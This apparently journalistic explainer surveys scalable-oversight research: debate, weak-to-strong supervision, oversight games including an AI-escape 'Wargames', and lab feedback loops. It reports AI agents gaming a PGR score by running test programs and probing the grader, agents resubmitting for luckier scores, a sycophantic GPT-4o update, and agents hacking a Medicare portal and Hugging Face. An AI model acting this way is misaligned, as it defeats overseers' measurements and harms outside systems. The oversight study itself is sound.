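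Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of debater and judge models, mostly because it gave the judge concrete reasons to reject wrong answers. For these pairs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points. Debate made no measurable difference for the other two pairs, in which the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

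The judges in those two pairs also checked less when they had a critic. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts by one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. It had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the verdicts it reached without a critic, but in 16% to 31% of those it reached with one. With a critic, it often just summarised what the critic had said.

Further rounds of rebuttal didn't change the results, so a single critique worked about as well as a full debate and took less computation. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. But based on their explanation, outsiders can ask any lab that says it uses debate whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

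Carro and colleagues tested human judges as well as AI ones, collecting 507 human judgements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the participants in each experiment to start with a false belief about the topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

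This is probably the best evidence so far that debate can correct people's mistakes, but 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised the result to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, although the fall could be due to chance. A lab that relies on AI judges therefore can't use the results for people as evidence that its debates work.

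A better verdict doesn't guarantee a better model after training, and the early evidence is mixed. Carro and colleagues cite Wells and colleagues (2026), who found that training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues also cite Kenton and colleagues (2026), who found that training with debate led models to exploit flaws in the reward less than ordinary training on AI feedback did.

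### Experts who can only rule answers out

All of these experiments need an answer key, but for some tasks no single person could write one. A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient might still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy from judgements like this.

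Suppose each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different expert's field. For every question, researchers pick one of the K experts at random and ask whether the answer is the one in that expert's field. Whenever the expert says no, the researchers have one answer that is definitely wrong. They then count how often the model avoided the ruled-out answer. If that share is q, the estimate of the model's accuracy A is:

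A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

To see why, suppose there are four possible answers. The model can choose the ruled-out answer only when it is wrong. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of three wrong answers, and because the expert was picked at random, there is a one-in-three chance that the expert ruled out that one. The experts should therefore catch about a third of the model's errors. If the model avoids the ruled-out answer on 270 of 300 questions, q is 0.9 and the experts have caught it on 10% of questions, so its real error rate is about 30% and its accuracy about 70% (3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7).

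This estimate is right on average but less precise than one from the same number of full answers. To match the precision of n full answers, researchers need n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) ruled-out answers. In the example, that is about 386 ruled-out answers for every 100 full ones. The number needed rises with the number of options and is highest for inaccurate models.

Yin and colleagues found the same pattern. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, 300 ruled-out answers gave an average estimate of 92.67% for GPT-5 nano's accuracy, and the full answer key gave 92.66%. On a set of Japanese financial reports with 16 possible industries, ruled-out answers gave an estimate of 10.75%, with a much larger margin of error than the 19.35% estimate from a sample of full answers. Combining the two kinds of answer usually worked better than using ruled-out answers alone.

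Yin and colleagues generated the ruled-out answers from existing answer keys, without involving any experts. The tests therefore confirm that the mathematics works when every "no" is correct, but real specialists will sometimes be wrong or unsure, and their fields overlap. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, which is natural for a diagnosis but not for a research plan.

### Checks with a known error rate

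An overseer who can't judge a whole answer may be able to check small parts of it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out how many such checks a person would need before accepting an AI's claim. In its main example, an AI proposes a conference schedule and claims the schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule has to meet, for example that no speaker is in two sessions at once. They then pick requirements at random and check each one against the original records.

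If the list has J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each random check has at least a 1/J chance of finding a problem. The AI can't talk its way out of this, because it doesn't choose the requirement and the records are fixed. If the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability c, a bad schedule passes a given check with probability at most:

1 − c/J

Multiplying these probabilities over many checks gives an upper limit on the chance of accepting a bad schedule. The organiser chooses an acceptable limit in advance, rejects the schedule if any check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed. Zhang and colleagues prove that the limit holds whatever strategy the AI uses, including one that adapts to earlier questions.

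Random spot checks are a poor choice when a single hidden error matters and the list is short enough to read. With 100 requirements, a 90% chance of carrying out each check correctly and a 5% limit on accepting a bad schedule, the organiser needs 332 passed checks, because 0.991³³² is just under 0.05. Each check is another chance to reject a good schedule by mistake. Reading the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and, at the same reliability, would catch any conflict at least 99% of the time.

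The method is much more useful when each check has a good chance of exposing any error. Suppose an AI claims to have multiplied two large matrices (grids of numbers). A shortcut called Freivalds' check tests the result against a random list of zeros and ones. It takes far less arithmetic than repeating the multiplication, and it catches a wrong result at least half the time. Five checks done without mistakes would let a wrong result through at most 1 time in 32 (about 3.1%). After allowing for human mistakes, Zhang and colleagues put the limit at 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for a person who spends the same effort redoing the multiplication once. But they assumed the human error rates for illustration, and nobody has yet tested the method on people.

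They did run simulations in which one AI questioned another without these bounded checks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1% of them. When Sonnet was also told that its opponent was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9.1%, but the difference could be due to chance.

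Haiku did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, even though Sonnet was no longer trying to deceive it. Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged, but only 25.0% of the right ones. An AI overseer that rejects most lies on one set of questions may be useless on a harder set.

### Imitating a dishonest model

In debate and consultancy experiments, models that argue for a false answer usually do so because the researchers told them to. The results apply to models that deceive people for their own reasons only if today's models can imitate such models well enough. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues state this assumption and note that earlier debate experiments depend on it too.

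The other methods don't fully avoid the problem. In the sandwiching experiments, the models mostly made honest mistakes, and many of the people who caught them did so by finding contradictions. Recchia and colleagues warn that a competent liar would avoid contradicting itself. Yin and colleagues' estimate is useful only if the model answers test questions the way it answers real ones. Zhang and colleagues' proof covers every strategy, but only for claims that people can break into suitable checks, and only if people carry out those checks reliably even when the AI is trying to confuse them.

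It is reasonable to test an overseer against a model that only imitates deception, but an overseer who passes may still fail against a model determined to deceive. Bowman and colleagues argue that debate makes a sandwiching experiment harder and more realistic, because it pushes even a well-behaved model to make the strongest possible case for a wrong answer. But developers train their models to be truthful, which may make them unconvincing liars. Carro and colleagues had to require their debaters to keep to a consistent line of argument, because two truthful models might otherwise have drifted towards the same position in different words.

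Training the model to persuade the evaluator can make the test harder. The models in Wen and colleagues' experiment became better at misleading people because training rewarded them for approval, though nobody told them to deceive. Fabien Roger proposed in 2024 that researchers do something similar on purpose, by letting a consultant choose which answer to defend and training it on how strongly the evaluator believes it. The consultant could then learn which arguments work on that evaluator. Recchia and colleagues didn't train their consultant this way, and their participants still did no better than if they had simply agreed with it.

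## Does oversight still work when the AI is much stronger than its overseer?

Oversight is scalable if it keeps working as the gap between the AI and its overseer widens, so a single good score can't show that it is. Suppose a lab's overseers catch 95% of a model's errors. They might catch 94% of the errors in the next, stronger model and 93% in the one after that, or they might catch 60% and then almost none. To find out which, someone has to repeat the test at several gaps, giving the overseer the same budget each time.

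Researchers have varied the capability gap between the AI and its overseer in two main ways. They have trained strong models on labels from much weaker ones, and had models play games in which one player tries to get past the other's oversight.

### How much of the gap weak supervision closes

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small model stand in for the human supervisor. This allowed them to study a student far more capable than its teacher while keeping the correct answers to themselves. For each task, they did the following:

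1. They trained a small model on ground truth and measured its accuracy. This weak supervisor then labelled new examples, making some mistakes.
2. They trained a larger model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on ground truth, to see how well it could do with correct supervision.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three results:

PGR = (weakly supervised strong model − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on ground truth − weak supervisor)

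If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on its labels 72% and the strong model trained on ground truth 80%, the PGR is (72 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the strong model is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it is as accurate as if it had been trained on ground truth.

According to Burns and colleagues, a student can beat its supervisor because a large model has already learned a lot about the task in its first stage of training, so the labels only have to bring out what it learned. With unlimited data and training, though, the student would imitate the supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, and the PGR would be 0.

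They tried this with models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which used about ten million times as much computation in training as the smallest. The trend depended on the task:

- On 22 language tasks, PGR rose with the size of the strong model and was often above 0.5 for the largest.
- On chess puzzles, PGR fell as the strong model grew. It could exceed 0.4 when the gap was small, but was close to 0 with the smallest supervisors.
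- On predicting which of several ChatGPT answers people would prefer, PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even when the gap was fairly small.

The last task is the most worrying because it is a step in ordinary RLHF. A lab that reported only the language results would greatly overstate how well it could train a reward model this way.

Which method works best can also depend on the size of the gap. Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the strong student model for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor. On the language tasks, the added term raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 at the widest gap, but smaller students did slightly worse with it than with plain training. A lab that tested it only on those students would probably have rejected it.

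*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) helps to explain when weak supervision fails. It derives limits on the strong model's error and concludes that the weak model has to be accurate and well calibrated (its confidence has to match how often it is right), and that the strong model shouldn't train on the weak model's labels for too long. Burns and colleagues had already seen the effect of training too long in their experiments. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen every training example once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR, but finding that moment required the correct answers.

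PGR is very sensitive to measurement error when the supervisor is nearly as accurate as the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 78% and the ceiling is 80%, an error of one point in measuring the student changes the PGR by 0.5. PGR is invalid when the weak model beats the supposed ceiling, as *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes for two of its own comparisons. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that differences in PGR between weak models weren't informative and mostly reported plain accuracy instead. It is sensible to ask for the supervisor, student and ceiling accuracies along with the PGR, because a student that recovers 97% of the gap to an 80% ceiling still gets about one answer in five wrong.

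### When agents try to raise the score

Because PGR is a single number, AI agents can work on raising it without a person judging each attempt. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April 2026 experiment in which a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervised a 4-billion-parameter one on predicting which of two chat answers was better. Two human researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

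The best method also did well on mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, but reached only 0.47 on code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics and made the strong model worse on code. Anthropic tried what it calls the agents' most effective method on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, puts that last gain at 0.5 points, which is within the noise. According to the report, the method used had scored 0.78 on the small models, so the agents' 0.97 method may never have had a production trial. The researchers suspect that they drew out the larger model's knowledge poorly, which is plausible. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a high PGR on small models will carry over to a lab's products.

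Some agents tried to game the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it skipped the weak supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer. On the coding task, where the model had to predict whether a program was correct, an agent ran the program to get the answer. Agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, and some changed one prediction at a time to see whether the PGR rose, which revealed the correct answer. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected gaming.

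None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Testing on harder or unfamiliar questions from the same field didn't always expose them, because those questions still contained the patterns the agents exploited. Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

PGR depends on how accurate the strong model becomes, regardless of why. An agent that ignores the weak supervisor can score as well as one that finds a way to learn from it, although only the second has made progress on oversight. A PGR of 0.97 is therefore good evidence that the strong model learned a particular task, but much weaker evidence that a weak supervisor could steer it. The result also comes from one pair of models, so it can't establish a trend.

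Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect this problem to get worse (*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, 2026). People designed PGR, which agents now optimise. If agents later design the measures too, a flaw that people miss in a measure would affect all the research that relies on that measure.

### A slightly weaker model as the researcher

In August 2026, Anthropic published a follow-up in which agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The full report, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, measures how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the agents closed. A model that improves from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap. This measure is similar to PGR, except that its ceiling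 is a perfect score. The results ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants).

In these experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 trained models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, so it was far more capable than the models it studied. Scalable oversight is meant for the reverse situation, where the overseer is weaker than the model. The study also used benchmarks to decide which methods worked, which avoids the difficulty of judging work that has no answer key.

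A smaller experiment came closer. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that used around 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through the full training, closed 72%.

This impressive result suggests that a model can help to align a slightly stronger one. But the difference in capability was tiny. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, Sonnet 5 scored 156 and the early Opus 4.8 scored 158. The result also relies on scores from Petri, an automated auditing tool, and Sonnet 5 had used Petri scores to choose its methods. Chen and colleagues add that the experiment covered only ten failures and didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive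 reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Asking less of the weak model

A weak model may be able to help a stronger one without knowing the right answer. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a weak model only to comment on a strong model's answer, for example by pointing out a missing condition, and the strong model then revised its answer. The strong model's accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions. On 60 competition mathematics problems, it rose from 71.7% to 75.0% (two more problems), even though the critic alone could solve only 40% of the 60.

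Some of this improvement probably came from having a second try. When the strong model made 16 attempts at each instruction-following problem, at least one was right 77.8% of the time without critiques and 90.8% of the time with them. The figure was still 88.0% when the researchers reused critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any.

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to answer as though it had received a helpful critique. Its average accuracy on instruction-following rose from 61.6% to as much as 68.7%. On 121 science questions, its accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. They kept only critiques that led to a correct revision, which required knowing the correct answers. The training method as it stands is therefore hard to use on problems whose answers nobody can check.

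### Oversight as a game

PGR measures what a cooperative student learns, so it doesn't show whether an overseer can stop a stronger AI that is working against the overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies that question by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it.

They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win. Every model received two ratings for each game, one for playing the overseer and one for playing the opponent, because a model might be better at catching deception than at deceiving. If the overseer's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

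p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the AI wins 50% of the time. One rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time, and one rated 400 points higher wins about 91%.

Engels and colleagues then asked how a model's rating at each game depends on its general ability. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They propose a curve with two plateaus. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game at all, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, its rating rises in a straight line until it plays as well as anyone can, like a perfect player of noughts and crosses. After that, further improvement in general ability doesn't help. A simple counting game produced roughly this pattern.

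If this curve is right, extending a trend can mislead in either direction. An overseer that improves steadily with each generation may be about to reach its upper plateau while its opponents are still improving, and one that seems hopeless may be just below the level at which it starts to understand the task.

### Chains of overseers

One possible way to oversee a much stronger AI is to work up to it in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger model. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the steps' probabilities of success. If each of three steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

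Adding steps makes each one easier but gives the chain more chances to fail. Suppose the final model is 600 points above the first overseer in general ability, and that ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability. Whether a chain helps then depends on how much the game favours the overseer when both players are equally capable:

| | Overseer has a 400-point advantage at equal ability | Neither side has an advantage at equal ability |
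|---|---|---|
| One step of 600 points | 24% | 3% |
| Three steps of 200 points, each | 76% | 24% |
| Three steps of 200 points, whole chain | 44% | 1.4% |

In the favourable game, the overseer in each short step is still 200 points ahead, and three steps are much better than one. In the even game, the overseer is behind at every step, so the chain is worse than a single attempt. Engels and colleagues prove that, with these slopes, a single step is best when neither side has an advantage at equal ability. Making the steps smaller isn't enough, so a lab that plans to have each model oversee the next needs evidence that overseeing is easier than evading oversight.

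In their weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues tried a chain in which each model supervised the next stronger one, with two intermediate models. The chain improved performance gap recovered (PGR) on chess, where weak supervision had worked much better across small gaps in model strength than across large ones. It helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting people's preferences.

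Engels and colleagues estimated success rates for debate and three other games. In Mafia, a party game, the overseers try to identify a hidden adversary among the players. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a flaw that the opponent has hidden in a program. In Wargames, an AI monitor tries to stop another AI from escaping in a simulated scenario. These are the results when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

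| Game | As general ability rises, the overseer's rating | As general ability rises, the opponent's rating | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slowly | Rises faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Stays mostly flat | 9.4% |

These figures already assume the best number of steps for each game. Debate's 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random, though it is much higher than the other figures. The estimates mostly fall further as the gap grows, and debate levels off at around 50%.

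In Wargames, more capable overseers did better while more capable opponents hardly improved, which is the trend we want. But overseers 400 points behind their opponents would still fail more than nine times out of ten, so a lab has to report both the trend and the success rate.

The success rates are also far below what people expect from other dangerous technologies. Engels and colleagues cite a US goal of keeping the chance of damage to a nuclear reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. An overseer would need a rating 1,600 points above its opponent's to fail only once in 10,000 games. The risk also accumulates with repetition, so if oversight succeeds 99% of the time and any failure is permanent, the chance of having avoided failure drops below half after 69 attempts.

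### What the games leave out

The 9.4% is calculated under simplifying assumptions, so it isn't the chance that a real lab could control a model 400 points above its overseer. Engels and colleagues ran only single steps, then calculated how chains would perform by assuming that ratings keep rising in straight lines with no upper plateau and that the steps are independent. In a real chain, a mistake in training the second model could make it a worse overseer of the third.

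The games were also simpler than the situations they represent. The hidden flaws in Backdoor Code only had to pass automated tests and were often obvious to people. A model that is good at describing an escape in Wargames may not be able to carry one out. As in most debate experiments, the models worked against their overseers only because the researchers told them to. For these reasons, real opponents could be more dangerous than the ones in the games, but a real lab could combine several kinds of oversight and keep people involved.

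Chatbot Arena ratings are also an imperfect measure of general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found a 62.1% correlation between these ratings and its own capability score, built from 12 other tests. The ratings come from people's votes, which evidently reflect ability but also other things, such as style. A 400-point gap is therefore hard to translate into a difference in ability between two particular models.

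The method is more useful than the percentages. A lab could use it to measure its own overseers and models on tasks like the ones it gives them, and publish both lines. Outsiders would then have some warning if the lines were about to cross.

### Who checks the overseer?

An AI overseer may itself be unsafe. The AI researcher David Krueger calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*. A developer argues that a model is safe because a safe assistant helped check it, but nobody has shown how to build the safe assistant. The argument resembles a mathematical proof by induction that shows each case follows from the one before but never proves the first case.

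In a small example from Anthropic's August study, AI agents sometimes cheated, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Claude Opus 4.8 checked the records of 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). But the agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so both agent and monitor could have missed any kind of cheating that the model doesn't recognise as such. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because this model's written reasoning still tends to reveal such attempts, but it warns that future models' reasoning might not.

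One reply to Krueger is that people could start with a model weak enough for them to check directly, then use it to check a slightly stronger one, and so on. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute describe a plan of this kind for automating safety research. It needs a first model that isn't secretly pursuing its own goals, and gaps between models small enough that each can do the research needed to align the next. If both conditions hold, the argument is no longer circular. It then depends on how reliable each step is, which people can at least try to measure.

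Bowkis and colleagues think such a plan could fail even if every model is honest, partly because models that share training data tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three overseers each miss 10% of serious problems. All three would miss the same problem in 1 of 1,000 cases if their mistakes were independent, but it could be as many as 1 in 10 if they share a blind spot. A lab that counts three AI reviews as three independent pieces of evidence could therefore be far too confident.

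Another reply is that people don't have to trust an AI critic if they can check the flaws it points out. Checking protects them from false alarms, but a dishonest critic could still leave out a real flaw. Krueger suggests requiring two approvals before a model goes into use, one from people working alone and one from people with AI help. A bad assistant then can't get a model approved if unaided people reject it. But people must be able to judge the work by themselves, which rules out the tasks that scalable oversight is meant for.

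Krueger accepts this drawback and would prefer that developers not build AI for such tasks, for example an AI chief executive. One commenter on the post replied that the danger comes from a model's ability, whatever job people give it. On this view, if labs keep building more capable models but train them only on easily measured results, the models may learn to manipulate the measurements. Labs should therefore either stop building such models or learn to oversee them. Krueger answered that limits on what models do and limits on how capable they become could support each other. So the disagreement is partly about which limits labs would respect, and oversight experiments can't settle that.

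### Does a better score just mean a smarter model?

Ren and colleagues raised a different objection in 2024. They suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability. If so, a lab could train a more capable model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing".

To test the idea, they gave 12 ordinary capability tests to 26 chat models and used a statistical method to extract the single score that best captured the differences between the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by this score. Two sets of questions that researchers often use in oversight experiments tracked general ability closely. The correlation was 77.7% for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 88.8% for QuALITY, the reading test from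 the first sandwiching trial. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Resistance to sycophancy had a correlation of −66.8%, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

This is a strong argument against treating a high score on GPQA or QuALITY as evidence of good oversight, but a weaker one against oversight experiments that use these questions. Ren and colleagues measured how well models answer the questions, while an oversight experiment measures how much a method helps an overseer judge the answers. Such an experiment needs difficult questions, so it isn't surprising that more capable models do better on them.

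The objection still applies when a lab changes the model and the oversight method at the same time, because judge accuracy can rise just because the new judge knows more. Comparing methods with the same models avoids this problem. PGR avoids part of it by comparing two copies of one strong model, since a more capable model should raise both the ceiling and the weakly supervised score. But PGR can still rise or fall with model size, as Burns and colleagues found for language tasks and chess. To show that its oversight has improved, a lab would have to test the old and new methods with the same overseers and models, at several capability gaps, and find that the new method does better than the old one as the gap widens.

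## What is a "tight feedback loop", and how could one tell whether a lab has one?

In a feedback loop, a lab detects a failure, corrects it, and checks that the correction worked. Nobody can test in advance every way a model might fail, so a lab has to catch some failures after they happen. Calling the loop "tight" suggests that the lab completes these steps quickly, but the word doesn't specify how quickly or how many failures the lab catches.

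The phrase became prominent through *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that is generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that the best way to handle the challenges of releasing AI was "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration". It argued that planning without experience was hard because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It also argued that releasing gradually more powerful systems would give people and governments time to adapt, and make it less likely that everything would depend on getting one release right.

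In 2025, OpenAI described this approach as the principle of iterative deployment. The company had come to see AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems rather than a sudden break, and it reasoned that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

### Three loops with one name

The 2023 plan is mainly about learning from public release. Users or outside researchers run into a failure, the lab changes the model or its rules, and the lab then checks whether the failure has stopped. OpenAI also hoped to learn about much broader questions this way, such as how society should deal with job losses, which could take years however quickly engineers work. OpenAI has also used the phrase more narrowly, saying that GPT-4 gave it a "faster feedback loop" for refining its content rules.

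A second loop runs while a model is still in training. A monitor or an engineer detects that the model is cheating or breaking out of its test environment. The lab then changes the reward, repairs the environment or stops the run, and the public may never hear of it.

Safety researchers have their own loop, in which they try an idea, measure the result and use it to choose the next experiment. In its 2023 plan, OpenAI justified doing this at a company that builds powerful models by saying that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. But a research loop can be fast without making any product safer. For example, Anthropic's agents got a score for each attempt at weak-to-strong training and raised their scores within days, but the method Anthropic then tried on a production model made no significant difference.

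A lab that says it has a tight feedback loop should therefore specify which of these it means. It could run hundreds of safety experiments a week and still take months to notice that one of its agents had broken into a website.

### Turning "tight" into numbers

To measure a loop, someone has to record when the failure began, when a person able to act on it found out, when the correction took effect and when a test confirmed that it worked. These times give the first three of the following measures:

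- **Time to detection** runs from the failure to its discovery.
- **Time to correction** runs from discovery until the fix is in place. If the fix depends on someone outside the lab, this includes the time taken to tell them.
- **Time to confirmation** runs from the fix to evidence that it worked. Announcing a fix doesn't stop this clock.
- **Detection rate** is the share of all failures that the lab finds.
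- **Blocking** is whether the lab holds back its next release while a serious failure remains open.

The times can be misleading without the detection rate. Suppose a lab has ten failures, finds nine within a day and never finds the tenth. Its average time to detection will look short because the tenth failure isn't in the average. The average time to fix similarly leaves out failures that the lab has found but not yet fixed, so the lab should report how long each of these has been open.

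A lab can estimate how many failures it has missed by having two teams search the same records separately. If one team finds 40 failures, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's failures. If it found about half of all failures, there are about 60 in total. The teams have found 50 between them, so about 10 remain. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same kinds of failure. The lab could also plant failures and time how long its staff take to find them, though this only tests for kinds of failure that somebody has thought of.

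The faster a failure does damage, the shorter these times need to be. Three days might be fine for an irritating writing style but is far too long for an agent that can copy a database in minutes. The time between releases matters too. If a lab releases a model every six weeks but takes eight weeks to discover a typical failure, each model goes out before the lab has learned from the previous one.

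### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because it had become sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives enough dates to measure most of the loop:

- Before the release, the automated tests mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead.
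- On Thursday, April 24, the rollout began. It finished the next day.
- By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation.
- On Monday, April 28, it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The lab detected the problem about three days after the rollout began. It made a first correction within a day and the full one about a day later. This is quick for a product with 500 million weekly users. The correction was also easier to trust than a newly trained model would have been, because it restored a known version.

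But the testers had noticed a warning sign before the release, and OpenAI went ahead because the numbers were favourable. A faster search for problems afterwards would not have addressed that main mistake. OpenAI later called the decision "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them perfectly. It was also adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. To confirm that this longer-term correction worked, someone would have to check whether those tests block the release of a later model that flatters people.

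User feedback was also part of the cause. The update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training, and OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The A/B test then relied on much the same kind of approval. Collecting ratings faster would probably have made the model flatter users sooner, because a feedback loop based on a poor proxy can worsen the failure it is supposed to catch.

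### The Medicare breach

The next case went much more slowly. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that had been set to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament:

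| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent fails to get non-public data from another agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| August 12, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
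| September 15 | The agency confirms that the portal is vulnerable | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

The public found out later still, on September 24, from reports such as *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The Australian prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

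OpenAI found the breach by going back over billions of evaluation and training runs, so live monitoring did not close this loop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) acknowledges that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. This may be why nobody noticed the breach at the time.

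The 29 days between OpenAI's record of the breach and its email are harder to excuse. OpenAI could restrict its own agent, but only Services Australia could repair the portal, and it couldn't start until it knew about the problem. The agency was slow to read the email, but it was already strengthening its systems four days after OpenAI sent the message. OpenAI told no one at the agency for the first 83 of the 88 days between the breach and the confirmation.

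The damage seems to have been limited. The agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, and OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The breach is therefore a good example of the kind of small failure a lab is supposed to learn from. It also happened without a public release, which shows that a lab can't contain all of a model's failures just by not releasing it.

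### When a failure stopped work

OpenAI had already paused some training in the summer, after one of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI didn't notice the attack for a week, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. In response, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and put its largest planned run on hold. It also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools.

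It also set a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes. This is much easier to test than "tight", but the 30 minutes start when the monitoring system flags the suspicious activity, possibly long after it began. A lab that always met the target could still have taken 54 days to discover the Medicare breach.

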